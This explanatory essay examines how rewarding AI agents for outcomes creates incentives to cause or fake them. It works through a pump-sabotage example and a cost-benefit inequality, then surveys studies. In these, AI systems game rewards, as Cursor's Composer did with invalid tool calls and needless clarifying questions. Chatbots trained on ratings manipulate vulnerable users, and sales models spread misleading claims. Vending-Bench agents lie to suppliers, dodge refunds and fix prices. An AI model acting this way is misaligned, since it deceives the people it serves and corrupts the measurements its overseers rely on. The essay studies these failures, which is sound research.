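# Rewarding AI agents on outcomes they can bring about

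## How a reward for an outcome becomes a reason to cause it

An outcome reward is a payment or a training signal that depends on what happens in the world after an agent acts. For example, a company might pay a software vendor for every sale the vendor's AI agent closes, or a laboratory might train a customer-service model on whether customers renew their contracts. Designers like such rewards because a result is often easier to check than the steps that led to it. But an agent with some influence over the outcome may bring it about, or make it look as if it had happened, in ways the designer would never have approved. Outcome-causing here means bringing about an event, or its recorded result, in order to collect the reward attached to it.

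The problem is older than AI. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a paper on how machines might learn what people want, cites Steven Kerr's 1975 article "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B". It also refers to what economists call the principal–agent problem, in which a principal, such as an employer, has to set incentives for an agent, such as an employee, who knows things the principal does not.

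Suppose a factory has a hundred pumps and two AI agents that look after them. The forecaster reads vibration data and warns of breakdowns, and the factory pays its operator $300 for each warning that comes true. The repairer directs maintenance robots, and its operator earns $500, after parts and labour, for each broken pump it returns to service. Both agents can change the pumps' settings. Every extra breakdown is worth another $500 to the repairer's operator, who therefore profits when a bearing runs dry. Once the forecaster has issued a warning, its operator misses out on $300 if the pump keeps working, and a small increase in pressure can make a doubtful warning come true.

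Paying for accuracy does not always encourage harm. If the factory also paid for correct all-clears, the forecaster could gain by quietly preventing a failure it had said would not happen, which the owner might welcome. But researchers were worried about the harmful cases well before AI agents were deployed in factories. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, give the example of a company whose internal betting market on whether a product will ship gives staff a reason to sabotage the launch. Some payment schemes remove that reason, but with n forecasters the principal may in the worst case have to pay on the order of n times as much as under a scheme that ignores the problem.

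### Influence that the designer wants

An agent may still need to affect the outcome it is rewarded for. A sales agent, for example, is useful only if it causes sales. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding the results of its actions, and the aim is ordinarily for the agent to influence the world.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, compare two systems whose outputs change the events they predict. When a collision alarm predicts a crash, the driver brakes and the prediction turns out false. This is acceptable because it serves the goal of fewer crashes. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by shifting its audience towards people and tastes that are easier to predict. Its designers intended only the better predictions, but they specified the goal without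 specifying the means. They could hardly have done otherwise, since putting a value on every possible means is, Krueger and colleagues judge, intractable in real settings.

Complaints about outcome rewards tend to run together three faults that need different remedies.

One problem with rewarding outcomes is that the agent may use forbidden means. A sales agent that lies to buyers makes real sales, which its employer wants, but by a method that the employer prohibits or would have prohibited if it had thought of it. Methods the employer hasn't thought of are the harder case. The essay *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* quotes the microeconomist Daniel Garrett on a climate-control system that is rewarded for reducing carbon dioxide. If the principal is thinking only of carbon capture, and overlooks a chemical reaction that would also reduce carbon dioxide but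 kill everybody, then in Garrett's words she "could end up providing incentives to kill everyone". Garrett says economists seldom study such cases because the conclusion follows so immediately from the set-up. Most of their models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so the absence of such disasters from the models is no evidence that they cannot happen.

The agent could instead corrupt the measurement by entering fictitious orders into the sales ledger. A rule about honest dealing with buyers would not cover this, because there are no buyers.

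The repairer illustrates the remaining fault, which is payment for an event that nobody wants. The owner wants fewer breakdowns but pays more when there are more of them. Honest methods and perfect records would not fix this, because the fault lies in the choice of event. The seriousness of the fault also depends on the event. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026), a legal study of markets in which people trade on future events, distinguishes rewards that give someone a reason to burn down a house from rewards that give a celebrity a reason to say a particular word at a press conference. In the celebrity's case, the harm falls mostly on the people who took the other side of the bet and on the market's reputation.

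### When causing the event pays

Whether an agent gains by interfering comes down to a short comparison. Causing the event pays when

**Δp × W > c + q × F**

where

- Δp is the rise in the event's probability that the agent's interference produces;
- W is the reward, net of anything the agent itself loses if the event occurs;
- c is the cost of interfering;
- q is the chance that somebody catches the agent;
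- F is what the agent loses if that happens, including any reward it has to give back.

Suppose a pump has a 5% chance of failing this month, and letting its bearing run dry raises the chance to 65%. Then Δp is 0.6, and with W at $500, the interference is worth 0.6 × $500 = $300 to the repairer's operator. If acting costs $20, the chance of detection is 10%, and the loss on detection is $1,500 in penalties and cancelled work, the right-hand side is $20 + 0.1 × $1,500 = $170. The operator therefore gains $130 per pump on average from sabotage.

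The owner could reverse the result by cutting the payment below about $283, raising the chance of detection above roughly 19%, or raising the penalty above $2,800. Any designer can adjust these same terms, and can also make the interference harder (a lower Δp) or more expensive (a higher c).

The comparison leaves out harm to everyone else. If the breakdown stops a production line and costs the factory $50,000, the repairer still gains $130, unless some of the $50,000 comes back to its operator through W or F. A small influence over the event can also be enough to give the agent a reason to act. With a reward of $1 million, an act that raises the event's probability by one percentage point is worth $10,000.

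The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against the probability of detection and the severity of the punishment. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply this to a pair of AI models, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that sometimes checks the answers. By the same inequality, the solver does better by behaving well when q × F exceeds what it gains from misbehaving, where q is the probability of an audit and F is the gap between the reward for a good verdict and the reward for a bad one. They also let q vary. Once penalties have made the solver well behaved, checking it mostly wastes effort, so the auditor has less reason to do it.

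Among people, the inequality apparently does not hold often in practice. In *Market Sabotage is Rare*, the economist Robin Hanson looks for traders who bet against a company and then damaged it, and finds few. In 2002 a systems administrator planted destructive code in the computers of the brokerage PaineWebber after buying options that would pay if its shares fell. He lost money and the authorities caught him. In 2010 someone who had bet against a European company poisoned its chief executive, who survived. The poisoner was also caught. Hanson concludes that successful sabotage needs an individual who can trade with their own money, do the damage in person and feel fairly safe from detection. People who insure buildings and then set fire to them fit this description much better than stock traders do.

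This is less reassuring about the pumps than about stock markets. A share price moves for many reasons, so one saboteur's Δp is small, whereas the repairer works directly on the machine, needs no accomplice, and any breakdown it causes looks like an ordinary one. Hanson similarly expects a substantial risk of sabotage only for events much easier to influence than a company's value. Many of the outcomes on which a designer would want to reward an AI agent are that easy to influence.

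Economists use the term moral hazard for the change in conduct that follows when someone will receive money, or has insurance cover, if an event occurs. It arises because the principal cannot see everything the agent does, and it tends to get worse as the task becomes more complex and opaque. Insurers, sports bodies and derivatives regulators have long dealt with it. An owner whose fire policy pays twice the value of the house is better off if the house burns, so the law requires an insurable interest, meaning a real loss that the insured person would suffer. A bet on a single pitch gives the pitcher a reason to spoil it. In November 2025, American prosecutors charged two Major League Baseball pitchers with rigging pitches for bettors. An event contract pays a fixed sum if a stated event occurs and nothing otherwise, so it rewards any trader who can make the event happen. American law therefore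 allows exchanges to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation.

### Four routes to the reward

Breaking the pump is only one way for an agent to collect the reward. Macey and Enriques write about contracts that tempt people to influence the "occurrence, description, or settlement" of an event. An agent could collect by influencing any of these three, or by forecasting the event.

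**Acting on the event.** The agent causes the event itself. Macey and Enriques worry in particular about contracts on website outages, flight delays and power cuts, because engineers, crew and sometimes outsiders can cause them. The dry bearing is an example of this.

**Acting on the measurement.** The agent makes the sensor report a fault while the pump keeps running. Its target is the settlement source, meaning the price, sensor, record or person whose report decides whether the reward is due. In a close parallel from financial markets, some short-dated event contracts settle on the price of a cryptocurrency at a fixed moment. Macey and Enriques cite research that finds bursts of trading in the currency just before that moment and large price reversals just after it.

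**Persuading whoever reports.** Whoever gives the reward often relies on a person to judge the outcome. A shift supervisor decides whether a stoppage counts as a breakdown, and a market's employee may decide which source settles a disputed contract. An agent that can talk to that person can try to influence the decision. AI systems have unusual scope to do this, because developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers. Krueger and colleagues note that a model can score better under such training by changing people's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy.

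**Changing the event by predicting it.** The agent only publishes a forecast, but the forecast changes what people do. Researchers use the term "performative prediction" for a forecast that changes the probability of what it predicts. Krueger and colleagues mention an investor who drives up the value of an asset by announcing that it will rise. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) describes a subtler case, in which a decision-maker asks an expert what would follow from each option and then chooses one. An expert paid for accuracy gains by steering the decision-maker towards the option with the most predictable consequences, even if another would turn out better. A forecaster comparing two maintenance plans, for example, would gain by favouring the one it can predict.

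The inequality covers all four routes with one adjustment. When the agent targets the sensor or the supervisor, Δp is the rise in the probability that the record shows the event, whatever happened to the pump. The effort and risk can differ greatly between routes. Wrecking a bearing takes time and leaves metal shavings, while changing one entry in a maintenance log may take a second. An agent that responds to the comparison will take the route with the largest margin, so a safeguard on one route may lead it to take another. For example, a strict inspection of broken pumps does nothing about false log entries for pumps that never broke.

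### Paying an agent and training an agent

So far the argument has assumed that somebody responds to the comparison, which is fair for a human contractor. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that employees have desires of their own, whereas a designer who could write down the correct reward function for a machine could simply program it in. An AI agent probably receives no wage either. It works because that is its default behaviour, as *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* observes, although computing power or some other resource might serve as a wage for a system that had a use for it.

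Three experiments from 2026 suggest that merely offering an AI agent a reward has very little effect.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven language models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as rival public policies, to find out which they preferred. The choices were consistent. The researchers then set the models writing tasks in a mock competition and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their piece won. Judges who could not see the offer compared pieces written for an outcome the model ranked high with pieces written for one it ranked low. They chose the piece written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. A plain instruction to try hard produced the better piece 76.8% of the time, so the models had room to improve. The models did respond to some consequences,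 since they wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful.

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, argues that an incentive affects an agent only if it enters the agent's decision, however the prompt describes it. In Su's 240 runs with two models, mentioning incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on how often the agents succeeded, though a sample of that size could miss a small one. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, found much the same in four tasks where the prompt did little more than restate a goal the model already had. In their bargaining game, however, the rules subtracted a penalty from a player's score for overstating how much it valued the goods. When the penalty was large enough to make lying a clear loss, the lying of five reasoning models fell almost to zero. A sixth model, Llama 3.3 70B, which does not reason step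 by step, barely changed. The most likely explanation is that a payoff changes a model's behavior mainly when the model calculates what it stands to gain or lose.

For AI agents today, the party that responds to payment is therefore often the operator, the person or firm that collects the money and chooses the agent's instructions, tools and version. The operator need not intend any sabotage. A firm that tries ten versions of a repair agent and keeps the one that earns the most may end up with the one that damages pumps the most, without asking why it earns more.

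That firm has in effect done a crude form of training, and training works whether or not anybody wants the reward. Suppose the repairer learns its job over 10,000 practice runs in a simulated factory, with one point for each completed repair. In a hundred of those runs it happens to leave a cooling valve half shut. If those runs end with more repairs than the others, the training algorithm makes half-shut valves a little more common in the next batch, and more common again in the batch after that. Nobody planned this, and the agent need not have learned that valves and points are connected. Agarwal and colleagues' definition covers this case, because they say a model has an incentive towards a behaviour when the training signal makes that behaviour more probable, whether or not the model ever reasons about rewards.

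The inequality still applies, now as an average over practice runs. The difference between its two sides is how much more reward runs with the half-shut valve earn than runs without it. The chance of detection now means the chance that the training process itself marks the act down, and the penalty means the size of that mark-down. A fine that a court imposes on the operator two years later does not count towards either. The agent must now also happen to try the act during training, or training cannot reinforce it.

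Learning algorithms also don't always discover every way to raise their score. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if the behaviour would raise the score, revealed if the learner would adopt the behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the learner does adopt it. An algorithm that learns only from immediate results may never learn that the valve affects next week's breakdown. The incentive is then present but hidden, and the agent behaves well for a reason its designers may not know. Krueger and colleagues showed that adding a second layer of training, which copies the best performers among several learners, can reveal such an incentive without changing the reward.

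What a trained agent ends up wanting, if that is the right word, is disputed. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it and does not by itself make the agent want reward. On this view, an agent rewarded for putting rubbish in bins becomes one that puts rubbish in bins. It would have no particular reason to seize the button that gives out reward, because thoughts about the button played no part in its past successes.

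Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, took snapshots of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run aimed at capability, before any safety training. They trained copies of each snapshot further on invented documents to give them opposite beliefs about what the automatic grader rewards. The copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. Højmark and colleagues agree with Turner that a model can earn high reward without representing reward at all. But they found that enough training can also produce a model that, much more like Becker's offender, acts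 on its beliefs about what earns reward.

The owner of the pumps would see the difference when the contract stopped paying per repair. A repairer that had only learned to leave valves half shut out of habit would keep doing so until someone trained the habit out, whereas one that acted on its beliefs about reward might stop at once and turn to whatever it believed the new contract paid for.

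## What AI systems have done when rewarded for outcomes

Researchers and companies have trained real AI systems on outcomes, or told them to achieve one, and several have published what the systems did. The misbehavior they reported was mostly flattery, lying and price-fixing, and the worst of it happened in simulations. No system in these accounts broke a machine to earn a repair fee, the behavior imagined in the factory example.

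### Learners that shift their own data

The earliest and simplest of these experiments were two small tests that Krueger and colleagues built in 2020 to see whether a learner would change the events that determine its score.

In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers in every round. Both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round, which makes it perfectly predictable. The learner can thus accept a worse score now for a better one later, a very simple case of changing an event by predicting it. In the other test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. The researchers set the learners to maximize only the current round's score, so a learner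 that worked as intended would guess zero and never cooperate.

Ordinary training algorithms almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The reward stayed the same, but the learners now often gave up current points for future ones, especially when the population was large or the copying frequent. A learner that had happened to cooperate in one round began the next with an advantage, so it was more likely to be near the top when the algorithm compared scores, and the copying then spread its tendency to cooperate.

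Failures also occurred without copying. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each possible action, failed the prisoner's dilemma test without a second layer of training. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It mostly repeated its last move, so cooperation and good scores tended to occur together, and the algorithm credited the scores to cooperation.

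Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site, where showing readers an article made them more interested in similar ones, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. With population-based training, the recommender learned to predict clicks sooner and changed its readers faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders more than 60% accurate, so testing a weak system would not have revealed it.

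The researchers tried to fix this by moving each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that a different learner received any later reward its actions produced. This returned behavior nearly to normal in the two small tests but did not work on the news site. The learners had no instructions to follow, and all their behavior came from training.

### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

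In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model is rewarded for getting a thumbs-up from users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. It talked to users simulated by other language models, which rated its replies. The researchers then trained it to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. They repeated this process with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

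There were four settings. In the therapy conversations, users wanted encouragement to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and gave higher ratings when they got it. Users with political questions liked hearing their own opinions repeated. Users booking a ticket did not know that the chatbot's booking tool had failed, and gave lower ratings if the chatbot told them. In the last setting, users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. Williams and colleagues call this last set-up unrealistic.

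Training caused harmful behavior in a model that had behaved well in almost all the same settings beforehand. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use, agreeing with extreme political views and telling users that failed bookings had gone through. Sometimes it tried to put users off travelling instead, by asking, for example, whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. With users who were considering something harmful, it stopped mentioning the dangers. Mostly, the model was persuading the person who reported the result. In the smoking case, it also affected the event being reported, since it got its rating by changing what the user did.

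In these first therapy runs, every user rewarded bad advice. Real patients would be unlikely to all do this, so the researchers divided the users into two groups. Some had a background description implying that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and only these users rewarded it for encouraging harmful plans. The rest were independent and preferred sound advice. Even when the vulnerable users made up just 2% of the total, the trained model encouraged their harmful plans and gave nearly everyone else sound advice. The result held when the descriptions left out the hint about gullibility.

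Training favours a chatbot that encourages only vulnerable users, because that behaviour earns the best ratings. Suppose two users in a hundred are vulnerable and give encouragement a thumbs-up and sound advice a thumbs-down, while the other 98 do the reverse. Over a hundred conversations, one with each user, a chatbot that encourages everyone gets 98 bad ratings, one that encourages no one gets two, and one that encourages only the vulnerable users gets none.

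Average scores can hide this behavior. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no differently from the original model on public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language.

Williams and colleagues tried to make the training safer by mixing standard safety examples into every round. Even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data, the therapy chatbot remained harmful, yet its scores on the public tests improved. A developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the fix had worked.

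They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one with a written set of principles and one that turned the rejected conversations into examples of what not to do. The filters often helped, but none was clearly the best. In the booking task, a filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to spot. In the therapy and political settings, the filter recognised most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot could still become harmful by learning from the borderline ones that got through.

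When the researchers let a trained therapy model reason before it answered, it almost always justified its encouragement as good for the user. They had not used written reasoning in training, so training on ratings had apparently distorted the model's reasoning too. The same training also made Google's Gemma-2 models more harmful, including a version with 27 billion parameters, so the problem was not limited to one small model.

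### Competing for customers, votes and likes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on outcomes closer to what a business wants than a thumbs-up is. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. A model wrote two versions of each, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the product they would buy, the candidate they would vote for or the post they would like. One training method taught the model to write more like the winning version. A second method also taught it to predict what the audience would say about both versions.

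The models' prompts included instructions to stay true to the description, the biography or the facts, so any increase in false claims came from training and went against those instructions. The audience's choice was both the outcome and the record of it, so influencing the outcome and persuading the people who reported it were the same act.

The abstract pairs 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, 4.9% more votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. But the sales pair takes its gain from one training method and its deception from the other, and the election pair combines results from two different models. The table gives matching results for the second method. "Contests won" is how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model's text to the original model's, so 50% would mean no improvement.

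| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Texts with false or misleading claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |

GPT-4o, a language model, did the counting. It checked the sales text for anything that might count as an unfair or deceptive practice, and the campaign statements and social media posts for figures that were not in the source. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article had said at least 78. GPT-4o also counted populist language in the campaign statements and encouragement of dangerous or illegal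 acts in the posts. Both kinds of content increased in both models.

The percentages are small. El and Zou tested each model on 1,024 items, so even in the worst case, the number of Qwen's posts with invented figures rose only from about 17 to 49. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 to 27, too small an increase to explain why it won nearly 6% more of its contests. Most of that gain must have come from pitches that the judge considered honest. In sales, at least, the deception seems to be more a by-product of a pushier style than the reason the model won more often.

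The results also depend on the audience. The first audience consisted of short character sketches, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The trained models again won more often, and misleading pitches and populist language again increased. But invented figures in the campaign statements did not increase on average, and encouragement of dangerous acts fell slightly.

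El and Zou tried the same training on an OpenAI model through OpenAI's paid training service. OpenAI's checks rejected the election training but allowed the training for sales and social media.

### Whether people are harder to fool

Simulated audiences may well be easier to fool than people. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the same small model often played both the chatbot and the user, and the researchers specified in prompts what the user would reward. El and Zou's simulated customers never received the watch case, so they could not find out that it was not silicone. The chance of detection in the earlier inequality was therefore close to zero. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might reduce the problem by checking claims against what they know and punishing false ones.

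Some of the evidence suggests the opposite. El and Zou showed pairs of sales pitches to 38 people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. The simulated customers had preferred it 55.9% of the time. The simulation therefore predicted people's taste in sales pitches well, but the participants bought nothing, so they could not be disappointed by a purchase. Williams and colleagues argue instead that only a few users need to be easy to manipulate, because a trained model can find them. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct.

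El and Zou point out that if people let AI assistants do their shopping, a sales agent trained on simulated customers will meet customers much like the ones it trained on.

The most direct evidence comes from companies that have trained models on their own users' reactions. Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can put a heart on a reply, and do so about once in a thousand messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one model to predict which replies would get a heart. They then rewarded the chatbot for replies that this model scored highly, and separately for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the ordinary chatbot, and a version with a third of that weight received 9.7% more.

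The chatbot had also learned to say goodbye more often. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the ordinary chatbot to 2.0% with the lighter weight and 2.8% with the heavier one. The version with the heavier weight sometimes said goodbye several turns in a row while the user was continuing the conversation. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the ordinary chatbot, and its helpfulness score was 16% lower.

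Here the people were real, and the chatbot learned its behavior in training. That behavior was a mild form of persuading the people who report the outcome. The chatbot became more cheerful and produced the kind of message that people mark with a heart. Some of the extra hearts may have been deserved, since users may like a cheerful chatbot. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a developer might also worry most about a model trained to please.

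Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on how users respond to its work, and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two ways the model gamed its reward. Composer reads files and runs commands by calling tools. The engineers had been discarding every example that contained an invalid call, so a failed task with an invalid call never counted against the model. Composer began to send invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and the engineers responded by counting those calls as failures. The model also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. The engineers changed the reward after they noticed that it was editing less and less.

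Both tricks acted on the measurement. Composer did not need to deceive anybody: a user who got a needless question instead of an edit could see that the work was not done, but the reward did not register it. Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make cheating harder to get away with, because people who want their work done will complain, and each trick then serves as a bug report. That is plausible, but it works only if the complaints reach the reward, and in both cases the reward lacked the signal that a complaint should have provided. The training still seems to have helped overall. In a live comparison, users kept Composer's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

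Other companies report gains from live outcomes and say little about gaming. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, used past click rates to train a model that rewrites advertisements. In a ten-week trial with 34,849 American advertisers, those who had the new model got 6.7% more clicks per view, a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The trial mainly measured clicks, views and the number of advertisements, so it does not show whether the advertisements became less accurate. It also had two protections that El and Zou's experiment lacked. The model learned from a fixed set of past results and could not experiment on live readers, and an advertiser had to choose each text before anyone saw it. Jiang and colleagues suggest live, repeated training as a next step, which would remove the first protection. *RELATE* (2026), another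 system for writing advertisements, includes in its reward the conversion rate, which is how often an advertisement leads to a purchase or another result the advertiser wants.

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) presents live feedback as a way to prevent gaming. Its developers had trained an earlier version of their video recommender on a second model's predictions of what users would like, and a recommender can exploit errors in such predictions. Training on users' real reactions removed that weakness and increased watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for the older method. But live feedback only removes errors in predicting users' behaviour. A recommender that raised watch time by narrowing people's tastes, as on Krueger and colleagues' news site, would look like a success on live feedback too.

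So people do not prevent gaming, but the gaming companies have reported is much milder than what Williams and colleagues produced in simulation. Real users may push back harder than simulated ones. It may also help that Meta gave hearts a limited weight and that Cursor tests each new version before release. Companies may also have missed some gaming, since a chatbot that misbehaved with 2% of its users would be easy to overlook.

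### Agents told to make a profit

In all the cases so far, training on the outcome produced the conduct. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, instead gives finished models a goal and watches how they pursue it. In its Vending-Bench 2 test, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, finding suppliers, negotiating by email, setting prices and handling complaints. A model's score is its average over five such years, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Only the final bank balance counts, and the instructions emphasise profit and tell the model to act without consulting anyone, according to the summary in *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

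Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, performed very well but behaved badly. It avoided paying refunds, and its review of the year listed "Refund Avoidance" as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars, according to the website Claude World. It won a 40% discount by telling a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, although it was also buying from their competitors. According to an Inc. newsletter, Andon Labs says the model made up the cheaper quotes from other distributors that it cited to suppliers. In the Arena, it organised its three rivals into a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Futurism adds that it sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later.

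Andon Labs' post *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that two later Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, also formed cartels, lied about refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8, released in May, only fixed prices, and did so less often. Some of the earlier behavior returned in June with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model lied to a supplier about a competing quote and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In an Arena round against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

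In July, Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 in the solo test. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* says that the model invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. According to TechFeed, Anthropic had said a few days earlier that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models.

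OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won that month's Arena round with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 (about $7,000) and Moonshot's Kimi K3 (about $3,200). The models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by the blogger Manton Reece (2026).

The bank balances in these tests were accurate. The models increased them through real transactions within the simulation, without tampering with how they were measured. An honest owner would forbid the models' methods, and competition law in most countries forbids one of them, price-fixing.

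This need not conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's finding that models hardly respond to an offered reward. They offered models a prize for doing a writing task well, whereas in Vending-Bench the task itself is to make a profit. A model that ignores side payments may still go to great lengths to follow its instructions, and in Vending-Bench it was told to make money, with little guidance on how to do so.

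Instructions don't fully explain the behavior either, because models given the same goal behaved differently. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) covers a post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena in April with clean tactics. Altman has an obvious interest in the comparison, though the results he cited were Andon Labs' own. Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers while GPT-5.5 dealt honestly with them, and that difference must come from how their makers trained them.

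The customers and suppliers were simulated, and a model that infers that this is likely may treat cheating them as harmless. Real machines would make a better test, but Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers only seven, with just over 500 human users and about $14,000 in sales. That is not much data for detecting occasional fraud.

Andon Labs summed up Opus 4.8 as better aligned than the older model but worse at the job. A business that chose its agent by final balance alone would have had a reason to keep the older model, even though it lied about refunds.

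## Setting the payment so that the agent does not profit from a loss

A business that pays for results cannot watch everything its agent does, but it can decide how much the agent gains from each result. That gain is W in the inequality Δp × W > c + q × F, the reward minus whatever the agent loses if the event occurs. When W is zero or negative, the agent gains nothing by causing the event, even if doing so is easy and unlikely to be noticed. Insurers have kept W low for about 250 years.

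### Only people who would lose may insure

In eighteenth-century London, anybody could insure a stranger's life. Francis's *Annals, Anecdotes and Legends*, a nineteenth-century history of life insurance, describes how a speculator brought more than 800 German emigrants to the city in 1765 and abandoned them in an open field without food. After several died, brokers took bets on how many more would die that week. Other brokers sold policies on politicians who faced execution, and on well-known people as soon as newspapers reported they were dangerously ill. Francis suspected that some of these policies had led to murder.

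Parliament responded with the Life Assurance Act 1774, which is still in force. It voids any insurance on a life or other event in which the beneficiary has no interest. The policy must name the beneficiary, who may recover no more than the value of that interest from all insurers combined. The reason given in the preamble is "a mischievous kind of gaming", with no mention of murder. Enforcement took time, and in 1777 a court still had to rule on policies that paid 100 guineas, for a premium of 35, if the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat, proved to be a woman. D'Eon could have settled the question at any time, and one writer of the time claimed to know of offers totalling £30,000 for the answer.

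American judges reached a similar rule without a statute. In 1872 Henry Crosser took out a $5,000 policy on his own life and signed over nine-tenths of it to a firm of investors, who paid the premiums. He died the next year, and the firm collected the money and gave his widow $500, less some fees. In *Warnock v. Davis* (1881), the U.S. Supreme Court let the firm keep only what it had advanced, with interest. The court found no fraud, but it objected that policies held by people with no interest in the insured person's life "have a tendency to create a desire for the event", meaning the death. That interest need not be financial. A parent has one in a child's life, because the court considered natural affection a stronger protection than money.

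Thirty years later the same court loosened the rule. John Burchard needed money for an operation and sold his life policy to a Dr Grigsby for $100 and a promise to pay the remaining premiums. In *Grigsby v. Russell* (1911), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes accepted that a stranger who insures a life acquires "a sinister counter-interest in having the life come to an end". But he upheld the sale because Burchard had bought the policy honestly and chosen a buyer he was not afraid to trust. Life insurance had also become a common way to save, and a ban on selling policies would have made them worth less to their owners.

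Grigsby gained from Burchard's death just as the investors had gained from Crosser's, so the ruling did not lower W. Holmes thought that requiring an interest had a different, perhaps more important effect, which was to restrict new policies to relatives, creditors and others with ties to the insured person. Such people are less likely than criminals in general to kill for the money. Other rules stop a killer from collecting the payout.

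### Interests that exist only on paper

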